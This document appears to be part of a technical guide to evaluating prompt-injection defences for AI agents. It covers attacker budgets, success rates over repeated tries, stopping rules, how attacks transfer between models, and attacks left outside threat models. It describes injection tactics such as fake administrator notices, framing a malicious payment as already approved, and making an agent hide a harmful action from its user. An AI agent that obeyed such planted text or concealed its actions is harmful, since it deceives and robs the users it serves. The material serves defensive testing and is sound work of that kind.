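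More rounds helped only modestly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The user's request made a larger difference. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of cases when the request left the choice of action to the text, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and in 17.3% when the request specified everything. A tester on a small budget who wants to find failures should start with open-ended requests.

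In the most recent of these studies, from November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, in eight teams of two. The agents shared notes and could see the best texts found so far. Each could try 20 texts, for a total of 320. The researchers also switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models. They used 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Using harmless goals tests whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm, but it also means a successful attack isn't necessarily dangerous.

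Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the strongest defender. Attacks collected in a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon within 150 tries. A tester who used one of these weaker models and stopped at 150 tries would have reported that Argon resisted every attack.

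The attackers also did better when they could learn from earlier scenarios. Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one without a record of past strategies, and in 95% when it could record what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Resetting the attacker before each scenario makes a test tidier but less realistic, because real attackers remember what has worked.

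### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A model's output varies, so the same text may fail once and succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

CAISI repeated each of its five injection tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula would give almost exactly 100%. It overestimates because the 57% averages tasks where the attack often succeeds and tasks where it rarely does, and repetition helps little when the attack rarely succeeds.

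Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show the same thing in more detail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. It attributes these figures to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, while *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes them to an adaptive test in coding environments.

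Anthropic's system card for the model supports The Decoder's account. According to the card, Gray Swan's benchmark measures attack success after 1, 10 and 100 tries, while success rates on the card's adaptive coding test were 0.3% after one try and 10.0% after 200. Gray Swan chose the benchmark's attacks from a pool that people had written against various models, keeping those that worked on several. The card charts the benchmark results for indirect injections alone and again with direct attacks added, which raised the rates, so anyone quoting a benchmark figure should specify which version they mean.

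The table compares the reported figures with two calculations. The first assumes that each attack attempt has a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every case. The second assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%.

| Tries | Reported | Same chance in every case | Two groups of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
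| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The second calculation fits well, although the two groups are invented. The general reason is that if p differs between cases,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k$$

where E denotes the average over cases. The easy cases fall early, and later tries are spent on the hard ones. Similar tries have the same effect, because a model that resists one text from a pool will tend to resist others like it. The three reported figures can't separate these explanations.

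They also do not show that 37% of cases are safe. If each try on those cases had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker would break only about 1% of them within 100 tries, but 63% within 10,000. Evaluators should therefore not extrapolate far beyond the largest number of tries they tested.

An attacker who learns between tries can offset this effect, since their later texts are better than their earlier ones. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If the chance of success per try had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly luck. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches the reported figure.

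Newer Claude models also mostly fall below the formula:

| Model and test | One try | Many tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, adaptive coding test | 0.3% | 10.0% in 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical environment without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

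The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the July 2026 figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security. On the July benchmark, attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, succeeded within 15 tries 16.5% of the time. The 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 in ten tries, because the benchmarks and attacks differ.

### Setting a budget

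The threat model should determine the attacker's budget, not the tester's convenience. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept defences that would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, but not ones that a cluster of GPUs could break in a day.

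For the bill-paying agent, the evaluator needs separate budgets for rehearsal and for real attempts. Suppose the thief rehearses for two weeks on a copy of the agent that takes a minute to process a bill, which allows 20,160 tries. If each try costs two cents, the total is about $400, far less than the $25,000 the thief could steal in a week. An evaluator who can afford only 800 tries can still run a useful test, but should record how far the test falls short of the threat model.

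Real attempts are limited mostly by the risk of getting caught. Suppose each bill has probability s of stealing money, probability a of raising an alert that ends the attack, and otherwise has no effect. If the thief keeps sending bills until one of these happens, the chance that they steal money first is

$$\frac{s}{s+a}$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of triggering an alert, the attacker succeeds before an alert about 17% of the time. If a better detector raises the chance of an alert to 50%, that falls to about 4%, even though the agent is as easy to fool as before. The company therefore needs to measure both probabilities, using texts the attacker has already improved in rehearsal.

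The budget should cover the attacking model and human testers as well as the number of tries. The results for Gemini 4 Argon show that a system can look safe after 150 tries because the attacking model is weak, so the evaluator should use the strongest model that the assumed attacker could rent. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, and advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand.

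### Deciding when to stop

To show that an attack works, the tester can stop at the first confirmed success. Kurakin and colleagues stopped work on a scenario when any agent found a text with a perfect score, all agents had used up their tries, or the whole run reached its time or cost limit.

To show that a defence holds, the tester should fix the budget for each case in advance and use all of it unless the attack succeeds sooner. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop while the result looks good. They should also decide in advance what to do if the attack is still succeeding on new cases near the end. For example, they might plan 1,000 tries on each of 100 cases, and extend the test if more than two cases have their first success in the last 300 tries. If they can't extend it, they should report the attack's success rate as a lower bound. A test of Gemini 4 Argon that stopped at 150 tries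 would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios in which the attack eventually succeeded.

When an attack stops improving, the tester should restart the search or switch to another kind of attack before concluding that the defence holds, because the plateau may only reflect the limits of that method. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed.

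An attacker that fails in all of 100 randomly chosen cases could still succeed in as many as 3% of all cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. A stronger attacker might succeed in more.

### What to report

A report on the bill-paying agent might include the following, with invented numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the agent's prompt and the filter, but no passwords |
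| Attacker | A named frontier model, plus two people for three days |
| Feedback | In rehearsal, the agent's reasoning and the filter's verdict; afterwards, only whether money arrives |
| Tries | 20,000 in rehearsal, then up to 15 real attempts per case |
| Cases | 100, none of which the attacker used in rehearsal |
| Success by number of real attempts | 2% after one, 6% after five, 9% after fifteen |
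| Alerts | 10% of malicious bills |
| Stopping rule | Fixed in advance; one extension allowed |
| Ordinary work | 96% of genuine bills paid correctly, against 98% without the filter |

The number of test cases is easy to omit but can change how a reader interprets the result. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer, the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded within 200 tries 85.7% of the time without safeguards and 92.9% of the time with them. Every 200-try rate in the results table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, the surprising increase with safeguards amounts to a single scenario.

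The report should also state what the success rate is a percentage of. Anthropic's test of browser agents allowed an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment, and 1.4% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded with improved safeguards in place. That figure doesn't show in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, but an attacker needs only one of them to work.

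## What a result against a weaker attacker shows

Testers often use a weaker attacker than the threat model allows, because strong attacks cost money or because a benchmark comes with fixed attack text. Readers then have to work out what the result implies about stronger attackers.

Suppose attacker B can do everything that attacker A can. For instance, A can send the bill-paying agent a bill, and B can also rehearse on a copy of the agent. Write $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the attacks open to each, $r(s)$ for the true success rate of attack s, and $\hat r_A$ for the highest rate that a tester measured with A's attacks. Sampling error aside,

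$$\hat r_A\;\le\;\max_{s\in S_A} r(s)\;\le\;\max_{s\in S_B} r(s)$$

The first inequality holds because the tester may have missed A's best attack. The second holds because B can copy whatever A does.

A success therefore carries over to stronger attackers. If a stranger with one bill can get the agent to pay, so can a stranger who has rehearsed. A failure does not carry over, because the stronger attacker's best attack may be one that the weaker attacker could never have found. Proof that the stronger attacker cannot succeed would also cover the weaker one. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to an attacker with full access implies robustness to one without it, but not the reverse. However, a failed search by the stronger attacker does not prove that it cannot succeed, so it does not rule out success by the weaker attacker either.

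Wang and colleagues apply this rule to published studies. They argue that a study testing one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can revise their attack. They say the same of tests with random errors, which amount to an attacker with no skill. Carlini and colleagues defend research on small changes to pictures, even though such changes match few real threats, because a classifier that fails against them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

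The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can choose a different text for each case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the relation formally. If $I(a,x)$ is 1 when text a succeeds in case x and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a I(a,x)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[I(a,x)\big]$$

Suppose one text works in six cases out of ten and another works in three of the remaining four. The best single text succeeds 60% of the time, but an attacker who picks the right text for each case succeeds 90% of the time. Both Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommend counting a case as broken if any of the attacks breaks it.

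*AutoDojo* doesn't follow this advice, because its success rates count only the new texts. On an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, the standard AgentDojo text succeeded in 58.6% of cases and the new texts in 52.4%. An attacker who has both can therefore reach at least 58.6%, and more if the new texts succeed in any case where the standard text fails.

### Attackers that cannot be ranked

The argument applies only when one attacker can do everything the other can, which isn't true of many pairs of attackers. For example, an attacker with the model's weights and a single try is neither stronger nor weaker than one without the weights and a thousand tries, so a result against one implies nothing certain about the other.

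With eight scales of capability, attacker B covers attacker A only if B is at least as strong on all eight. If the scales were independent and had no ties, an evaluator could rank only one in 128 pairs of attackers. The true share is higher because well-funded attackers tend to be strong on several scales at once, but an evaluator should still check each scale before calling one attacker stronger.

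The attackers' goals may differ too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing success rates across goals. One attack might use a hidden trigger to make a robot take an action the attacker chose, while another might use a printed patch to make it do its job badly. These are different risks, even if both attacks succeed 40% of the time.

The bill-paying company might worry about a skilled stranger with two weeks to rehearse and about a purchasing clerk with no technical skill who can edit the supplier list. It could test against each separately, or against one attacker with both sets of abilities. Only the combined test covers a stranger and a clerk who work together.

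### Why a stronger attacker can score lower

A stronger attacker's best available attack succeeds at least as often as a weaker attacker's, but testers may not find that attack, so the stronger attacker's measured success rate can be lower. Against the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, the attacking model in AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases when it could only count successes. When it was also given the reason for each failure and the filter's internal scores, the rate fell to 23.4%. After the attacking model was told that the filter was removing its texts, it rewrote them to get past the filter, but the new texts were worse at getting the agent to act.

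More feedback sometimes helps the attacker. When the attacker learned which user requests each text had worked on, its success rate in the travel setting rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

The reversal on Qwen3-4B in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* was larger, with 24.1% for the white-box method and 45.2% for the black-box one. The white-box search used more computing time, 21.9 hours per run compared with 2.4. But it could change only 30 tokens around a fixed statement of the attacker's goal, while the black-box method could write fluent sentences around that statement, such as a fake notice from an administrator.

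In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the gradient-guided choice of tokens with a random choice and changed nothing else. On two of AgentDojo's settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. So the white-box method got almost no benefit from access to the weights, which was supposed to make its attacker strong.

The skill of the attacking model made a much larger difference. When GPT-5 wrote texts meant to work across many tasks, attacks on a GPT-5 agent succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the cheaper GPT-5-mini wrote them.

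Carlini and colleagues treat it as a sign of a faulty attack when an attacker with less access does better than one with more. They advise testers to look at the cases that only the attacker with less access could break and find out why the other attack missed them. They also suggest checks that need no second attacker. Allowing larger changes to the input should never lower the success rate, and an attack that can change an image without limit should always fool an image classifier.

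Until the tester has fixed the attack, the higher figure is the one to use for both attackers. An attacker with the weights of Qwen3-4B can succeed at least 45.2% of the time, and one who sees PIGuard's scores can succeed at least 28.0% of the time.

### When zero successes mean little

Suppose a defended agent resists the standard text in all 629 AgentDojo cases. If the cases were independent draws, each with probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{629}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

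$$p=1-0.05^{1/629}\approx 0.0048$$

So the true rate is probably below about 0.5%, but only for this text on tasks like these.

Even that limit may be too optimistic, because the cases are not independent. They reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks in different combinations. If success depended only on the attacker's task, the test would contain 27 independent observations, and the same formula would give a limit of 10.5%.

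The test is an even smaller sample of attacks, because the evaluator has tried only one of the texts an attacker might write. If that text failed, the upper confidence limit on the share of texts that would ever work is still 95%. A real attacker also doesn't choose texts at random, but keeps the ones that work.

In AutoDojo's tests of PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the standard text failed in all 389 cases, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 0.8%. The revised texts reached 28.0%. The limit was correct for the standard text but didn't apply to the revised ones.

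An attack success rate of zero can also be due to the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the standard text succeeded in only 0.3% of AutoDojo's cases (one in 389). With a defence added, the rate was 0.0% for most of the ten defences tested, including the filter PromptGuard. On GPT-4o-mini, which follows the standard text far more often, PromptGuard lowered the text's success rate only from 58.6% to 54.2%. A report on a defence should therefore give the success rates with and without it. If the rate without the defence is close to zero, the tester needs a different attack or model to show whether the defence works.

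*AutoDojo* also cites an evaluation of the defence CaMeL on the AgentDyn benchmark in which no attack succeeded against any model, but the agents completed none of the users' tasks, with or without an attack.

Repeating a weak attack many times gives a more precise estimate of how often that attack succeeds, but it doesn't show how often a stronger one would. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes attempts to get harmful answers from Claude models. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that disguised the request in fixed ways had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2%. An adaptive search that tried variations and pursued the most promising succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5.

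The study also shows that a good result can go out of date with the next release. A single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 but 7.63% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 did better in one of the categories where Fable 5 was weakest.

### When surviving a weaker attacker is persuasive

A defence's success against a limited attacker is good evidence of its security if real attackers face the same limit. If a bank cuts every reference line at 140 characters, even a skilled stranger can't fit more than that in one log entry, so imposing the same limit in a test doesn't make the attacker weaker than a real one. Something other than the defence being tested has to enforce the limit, and the evaluator should try to exceed it.

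The evaluator should also check that the limit restricts the attacker as much as the test assumes. The detector in the bill-paying example reads a whole day's log entries together, so a stranger could spread a longer text over several bills. A test with a single 140-character entry would then use too weak an attacker, even though the bank always enforces its limit.

Surviving a weaker attacker is also persuasive evidence when the defence blocks a type of action regardless of how the attacker words the text. CaMeL splits the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other processes untrusted text but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, the software checks where the arguments came from and whether a policy allows them. Another defence, ROPE, blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as an account number, comes from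 untrusted content.

In AutoDojo's banking setting, neither the standard attack text nor the revised texts succeeded against CaMeL on any of five models. The main reason to expect this result to last is CaMeL's design, which gives an attacker no obvious way to benefit from rewording the bill. The test mainly checks that the software and its policies match that design.

Such defences still have gaps. With ROPE, the standard text still succeeded in 15.2% of Slack cases on GPT-4o-mini, and *AutoDojo* describes the protection as holding only when the policies are correct. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways to leak information past CaMeL, and the defence is not designed to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 66.7% to 26.3%.

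For defences without such a design, the tester can show that the attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying each new attack on models that other researchers have already broken, or on models built to be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this advice into a test for image classifiers. They slightly modified a defended network to guarantee that every image had an altered version, within the attacker's limits, that the network would misclassify. Any correct attack should then find one. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it.

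Testers can check whether an attacker is able to find a weakness by planting one. For example, a company testing a bill-paying agent could build a copy of its filter that ignores any sentence containing the word "remittance", then let the attacker practice against the copy without telling it about the gap. If the attacker can't find the gap in two weeks, its failure against the real filter is little evidence that the filter is secure. An attacker that finds the gap might still miss a subtler one, but the company has confirmed that it can find at least some weaknesses.

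### A small test of Progent

To test the defence Progent, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* repeated an experiment by Progent's designers on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker task, and ran each pair three times.

| Setting | No defence, standard text | Progent, standard text | Progent, adapted text |
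|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted text targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules for each user's task and can loosen them after reading a tool's output. This seemed the easiest part of Progent to fool, so the text presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved. On average, it did worse than the standard text. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it.

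The workspace row adds nothing to the comparison because the undefended agent already resisted every attack there. In the run the researchers examined, the agent read the malicious instructions but only answered the user's question. Without the workspace row, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so the drop with Progent is still large.

The drop is decent evidence that Progent stops the standard text on this model, since that text clearly worked without Progent. The evidence that it stops adaptive attackers is much weaker, and the researchers point out that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not test a gradient-based attack or one that used only tools the rules already allowed. The three runs gave similar results, which shows only that the same text performs consistently.

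They also never tried the adapted text on the undefended agent, which would have been an easy way to distinguish between the two explanations. If the text had succeeded there in, say, 40% of cases, its 2.6% success rate against Progent would be impressive, but if it had succeeded in only 3%, the attack would have nearly always failed even without Progent.

The AutoDojo results are better evidence, because the same search that greatly raised the success rate against several filters gained little against Progent. Revising the standard text changed the success rate from 8.2% to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2.8% to 4.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. However, six rounds is still a short search.

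### One-way transfer in a public competition

The most extensive evidence on how attacks transfer between systems comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attacker usually had to get the agent to take a harmful action and conceal it from the user in its final answer.

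The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. All of these models have since had successors, and according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times.

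Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because the participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But this knowledge raises only the best rate that participants could reach. The reported rate averages over all attempts, including failed experiments, so a practised attacker could do much better. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the main results.

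After the competition, the researchers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could run it. Success depended heavily on which model the attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise describes attacks transferring from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

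The inequality for attackers holds by logic, but this pattern is an observation about these models. A fairly simple explanation is that a robust model stops most texts, so the few that get through are unusually effective. Dziemian and colleagues think these texts exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while texts that work only on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks.

Some of the transfer may come from participants taking a text that worked on one model and adapting it for another, which would make attacks seem more general than they are. The group of 44 is also small, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all of them. This seems right for someone with several such texts, but each text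 failed more than half the time on some models.

How well an attack transfers to another model depends on whether the two models are from the same family, as well as on how robust the target is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that texts optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

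Evaluators who borrow attacks should therefore find out which models those attacks have already broken. Gray Swan published 95 of the competition's attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and failed on every closed model. That made them safe to release but also a very easy test. Any closed model from the competition would pass it, so passing is little evidence that a new model is secure. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 would be far more informative.

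### How much a passed test should change a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Call a defence strong if a stranger with two weeks to rehearse could not succeed more than 5% of the time, and weak otherwise. Suppose that before any test, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the defence is strong. After it passes a test, Bayes' rule gives

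$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.2\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{strong})}{0.2\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{strong})+0.8\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{weak})}$$

| Test | Chance that a strong defence passes | Chance that a weak defence passes | Chance that a defence that passed is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Clumsy adaptive attack | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Skilled adaptive attack | 90% | 10% | 69% |

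When a defence survives a fixed attack text, the evaluator learns little about its strength, because most weak defences survive that text too. Surviving an adaptive attack is also weak evidence if the attack is clumsy. Surviving a test is stronger evidence the more often that test catches weak defences, and testers can estimate this rate by running the same attack on defences already known to be weak.

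For published defences, even 60% may be too low a pass rate to assume for weak ones. Researchers seldom publish a defence that fails its own test, so nearly every weak defence in the literature has passed one. If weak and strong defences both pass 95% of the time, the evaluator's estimate stays at 20%. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked suggest that the real rates are close to this. A second test with similar fixed text adds little, because most weak defences that passed the first will also pass the second.

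Failing the easy test is far more informative than passing it. With the same invented numbers, a strong defence fails against the fixed text 5% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, so a failure lowers the chance that the defence is strong from 20% to about 3%. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap test first and pay for a skilled attacker only if the defence passes.

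## Handling capabilities left out on purpose

Every test leaves out some of the attacker's abilities. The company with the bill-paying agent might have a skilled attacker with a large budget test the agent using bills from strangers, and still not know what would happen if someone rewrote the payment tool's description. Leaving an ability out can be reasonable, but readers need to know what is missing and why, because some reasons are more worrying than others.

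### Reasons for an exclusion

| Reason | Example for the bill-paying agent | What the evaluator owes the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Another control covers it | Payments above the daily limit | The name of the control, who runs it, and evidence that it works |
| It would defeat any defence | A thief who controls the bank's own computers | An argument that no other design would help |
| Testing it is unsafe or unlawful | Breaking into a real supplier's mailbox | The obstacle, and the nearest safe substitute |
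| The test does not exist yet | Instructions hidden in the payee's name, which appears in the bank's replies | A plain statement that the result is unknown, and what it would cost to find out |
| It is irrelevant to the claim | Bills that make the agent write a misleading summary | A claim narrow enough to make this obvious |

A control justifies leaving out an attacker capability only if it keeps working during the attack. The accountant's Friday check against the bank statement meets this condition, because a thief who fools the agent still can't change the statement. A second language model that reads the same bills is a weaker control, since the same text might work on both models. Where possible, a test should show that the control works, such as trying to pay $5,001 when the limit is $5,000 and checking that the payment tool blocks it.

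Evaluators often write "any defence" when they mean any defence of the type they are testing. An attacker who can rewrite the model's weights defeats every filter on incoming text, but not a payment tool that refuses accounts not on the supplier list. If evaluators write "any filter" instead, a buyer can see that a different type of defence might help.

When a step is unlawful, the tester can often skip it and simulate its result. They can't break into a supplier's mailbox, but they can put a bill in the test mailbox that appears to come from that supplier. This shows how the agent would respond, though not how hard the break-in would be.

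The lack of a test is the weakest reason for leaving out a capability, because it has nothing to do with what attackers can do. Neither does cost. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because using all the cases would have been too expensive. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. They disclose that they chose the 40 cases from vulnerable ones, so readers can see that some of the increase may come from easier targets.

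Whether a capability is relevant depends on the exact wording of the security claim. An attacker's ability to make the agent write misleading summaries is irrelevant to a claim about payments to the wrong account, but it becomes relevant if the company's website says that the agent is "secure against prompt injection".

### How Common Criteria treats assumptions

Common Criteria, the certification standard behind the attack-potential points, lets a developer list assumptions about the conditions in which customers will use a product, such as that the administrators' consoles will be in a room with restricted access. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them.

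The standard limits this freedom in two ways. An assumption can concern only the product's surroundings, not the product itself, because the evaluation is meant to test the developer's claims about the product. Each assumption also needs at least one matching objective for the surroundings, so that someone is responsible for making it true. For example, an objective for an operating system might be that untrusted networks can reach it only through one file-transfer protocol. The buyer can meet this objective by installing a certified firewall and configuring it to allow only that protocol. If the objective is that administrators do not act maliciously, the buyer can add penalties to the administrators' contracts.

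The standard also covers components that nobody can evaluate because the evidence isn't available. They count as part of the environment, and the objectives must state that they work as intended. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model could treat that model the same way.

However, the certificate doesn't show that anyone has met these objectives. Common Criteria leaves that check to the buyer and does not force the buyer to make it. An AI evaluation should therefore also name the person responsible for each assumption and the check they will carry out:

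| Assumption | Duty | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool's description is the one the company approved | Compare it with the approved copy before each run, and stop if they differ | Engineers | Change one word in a test copy and confirm that the agent stops |
| The daily limit works | Refuse payments that would take the day's total above $5,000 | Finance team | Try to exceed the limit every month |

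There is some evidence that the duty in the first row works. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built a similar comparison into COBRA, a defence for agents that operate a computer (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). In five test cases, someone changed a website's or tool's description after the user had approved it. The attack succeeded in four of the five without the comparison and in none with it.

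The assumptions an evaluator may make depend on which components the product includes. A company that sells only the detector could assume that the action log is accurate, but a company making a claim about the whole payment system could not, because the log is part of that system.

Common Criteria does not regulate how developers compile their list of threats and assumptions. It notes that evaluators can help detect unrealistic assumptions, and that the usefulness of the result depends strongly on the list's quality.

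### Attacks outside the threat model

Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack outside the stated threat model as a break of the defence, though they still call it "important and useful research". This rule could let authors define threats away. For example, a company might claim only that its filter stops malicious emails containing the word "password". An attacker could easily get past the filter by leaving the word out, but this would not count as a break. The rule still works if readers judge separately whether the claim is true and whether it is useful to them. An attack outside the threat model can show that the claim is nearly worthless, even though it can't show that the claim is false.

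Carlini and colleagues also limit which capabilities authors can exclude. They see "no justification" for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defence, and they describe withstanding such an attacker as a bare minimum.

The objection is stronger when authors exclude an attack after watching it succeed, because the published success rate may then be zero only because of the exclusion. Readers can deal with this if the authors count what they left out. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks and report that none succeeded among the 1,259 within its threat model. They also explain the other 53:

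| Benchmark | Attacks | Outside the count | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (agents that operate a computer) | 51 | 30 | They use channels, such as email protocols, that COBRA's network check does not inspect; another part of COBRA blocked them |
| WASP | 21 | 2 | The harm lies in the meaning of text that the agent may send |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 13 | A compromised server does something harmful in response to a normal call |
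| MCPSecBench (connections between agents and tools) | 17 | 8 | Mostly flaws in the connecting software |

COBRA blocked the 30 OS-Harm attacks anyway, which leaves 23 excluded attacks. If all 23 had succeeded, the overall attack success rate would be 1.8%, so the exclusions hardly affect the main result. On MCPSecBench alone, the same assumption gives 8 successes out of 17, or 47%. A buyer worried about flaws in the connecting software therefore learns little from the reported rate of zero.

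### What CaMeL left out

CaMeL is a two-model defence that turns the user's request into a program, and its designers were unusually open about its limits. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, quotes their answer to whether it solves prompt injection: "No, prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." They point out that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and may stop reading approval requests if they get too many.

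Besides misleading summaries, CaMeL's designers left out attacks through the user's request, which they trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that an attacker might trick a user into pasting in malicious text. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise a similar objection and suggest screening the user's first message, but don't test whether this would stop attacks.

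Another excluded capability is changing a document that tells the agent what to pay. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers placed this case outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic check counted as a successful attack.

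The payment case is probably not an example of defining a threat away, because Garby and colleagues found similar leftover cases in four independently built systems. These systems track where data came from, so they can't distinguish a false payment request in a file from a genuine one with the same origin. But the bill-paying agent's whole job is to pay what documents say, so an exclusion that removes one awkward case from a general benchmark would remove the main threat to this company.

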